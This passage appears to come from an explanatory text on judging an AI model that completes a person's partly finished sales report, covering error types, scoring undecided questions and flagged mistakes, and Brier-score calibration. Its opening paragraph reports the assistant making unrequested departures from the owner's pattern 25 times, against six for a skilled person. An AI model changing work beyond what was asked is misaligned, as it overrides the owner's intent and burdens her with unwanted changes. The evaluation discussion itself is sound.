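The assistant and the skilled person had similar totals but made different mistakes. The assistant was better at noticing when an owner meant to depart from the pattern. But it also departed from the pattern 25 times when the owner wanted to keep it, compared with six times for the skilled person, so an owner tired of unrequested changes would prefer the person.

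Which column the returned goods belong in depends on what Mara wrote beforehand. If she wrote "gross sales", copying also gives the right answer, so the assistant's success doesn't show that it understood her. If she wrote "net sales", the assistant can be right only by finding something other than her two totals, such as a heading or an earlier report.

If the owner marked a question undecided, no answer can match her plan, so researchers should instead record whether the finisher told her that it had made a choice. They should also record whether the finisher flagged its wrong answers, since a flagged mistake is easier to correct. A blank isn't a correct answer, but it shouldn't count the same as an unflagged mistake.

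Her answers can also test whether the assistant is as confident as it should be, which matters because the rule for asking questions depends on its confidence. For each answer, the assistant states the probability that it is correct before the researchers reveal hers. The *Brier score* is the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. An assistant that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% averages 0.16. If it is right equally often but always states 97%, it averages about 0.19, because each wrong answer scores 0.94. Park and colleagues scored some of their simulations this way.

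Mara won't organise four finishers for a sales report, but before she opens the file tonight, she can spend a minute writing down how she would have treated the returns and the closed store, and whether she wanted a comparison at the end. She should also keep her original file. If she accepts a finished report that differs from her note, she will at least know that she is changing her mind.
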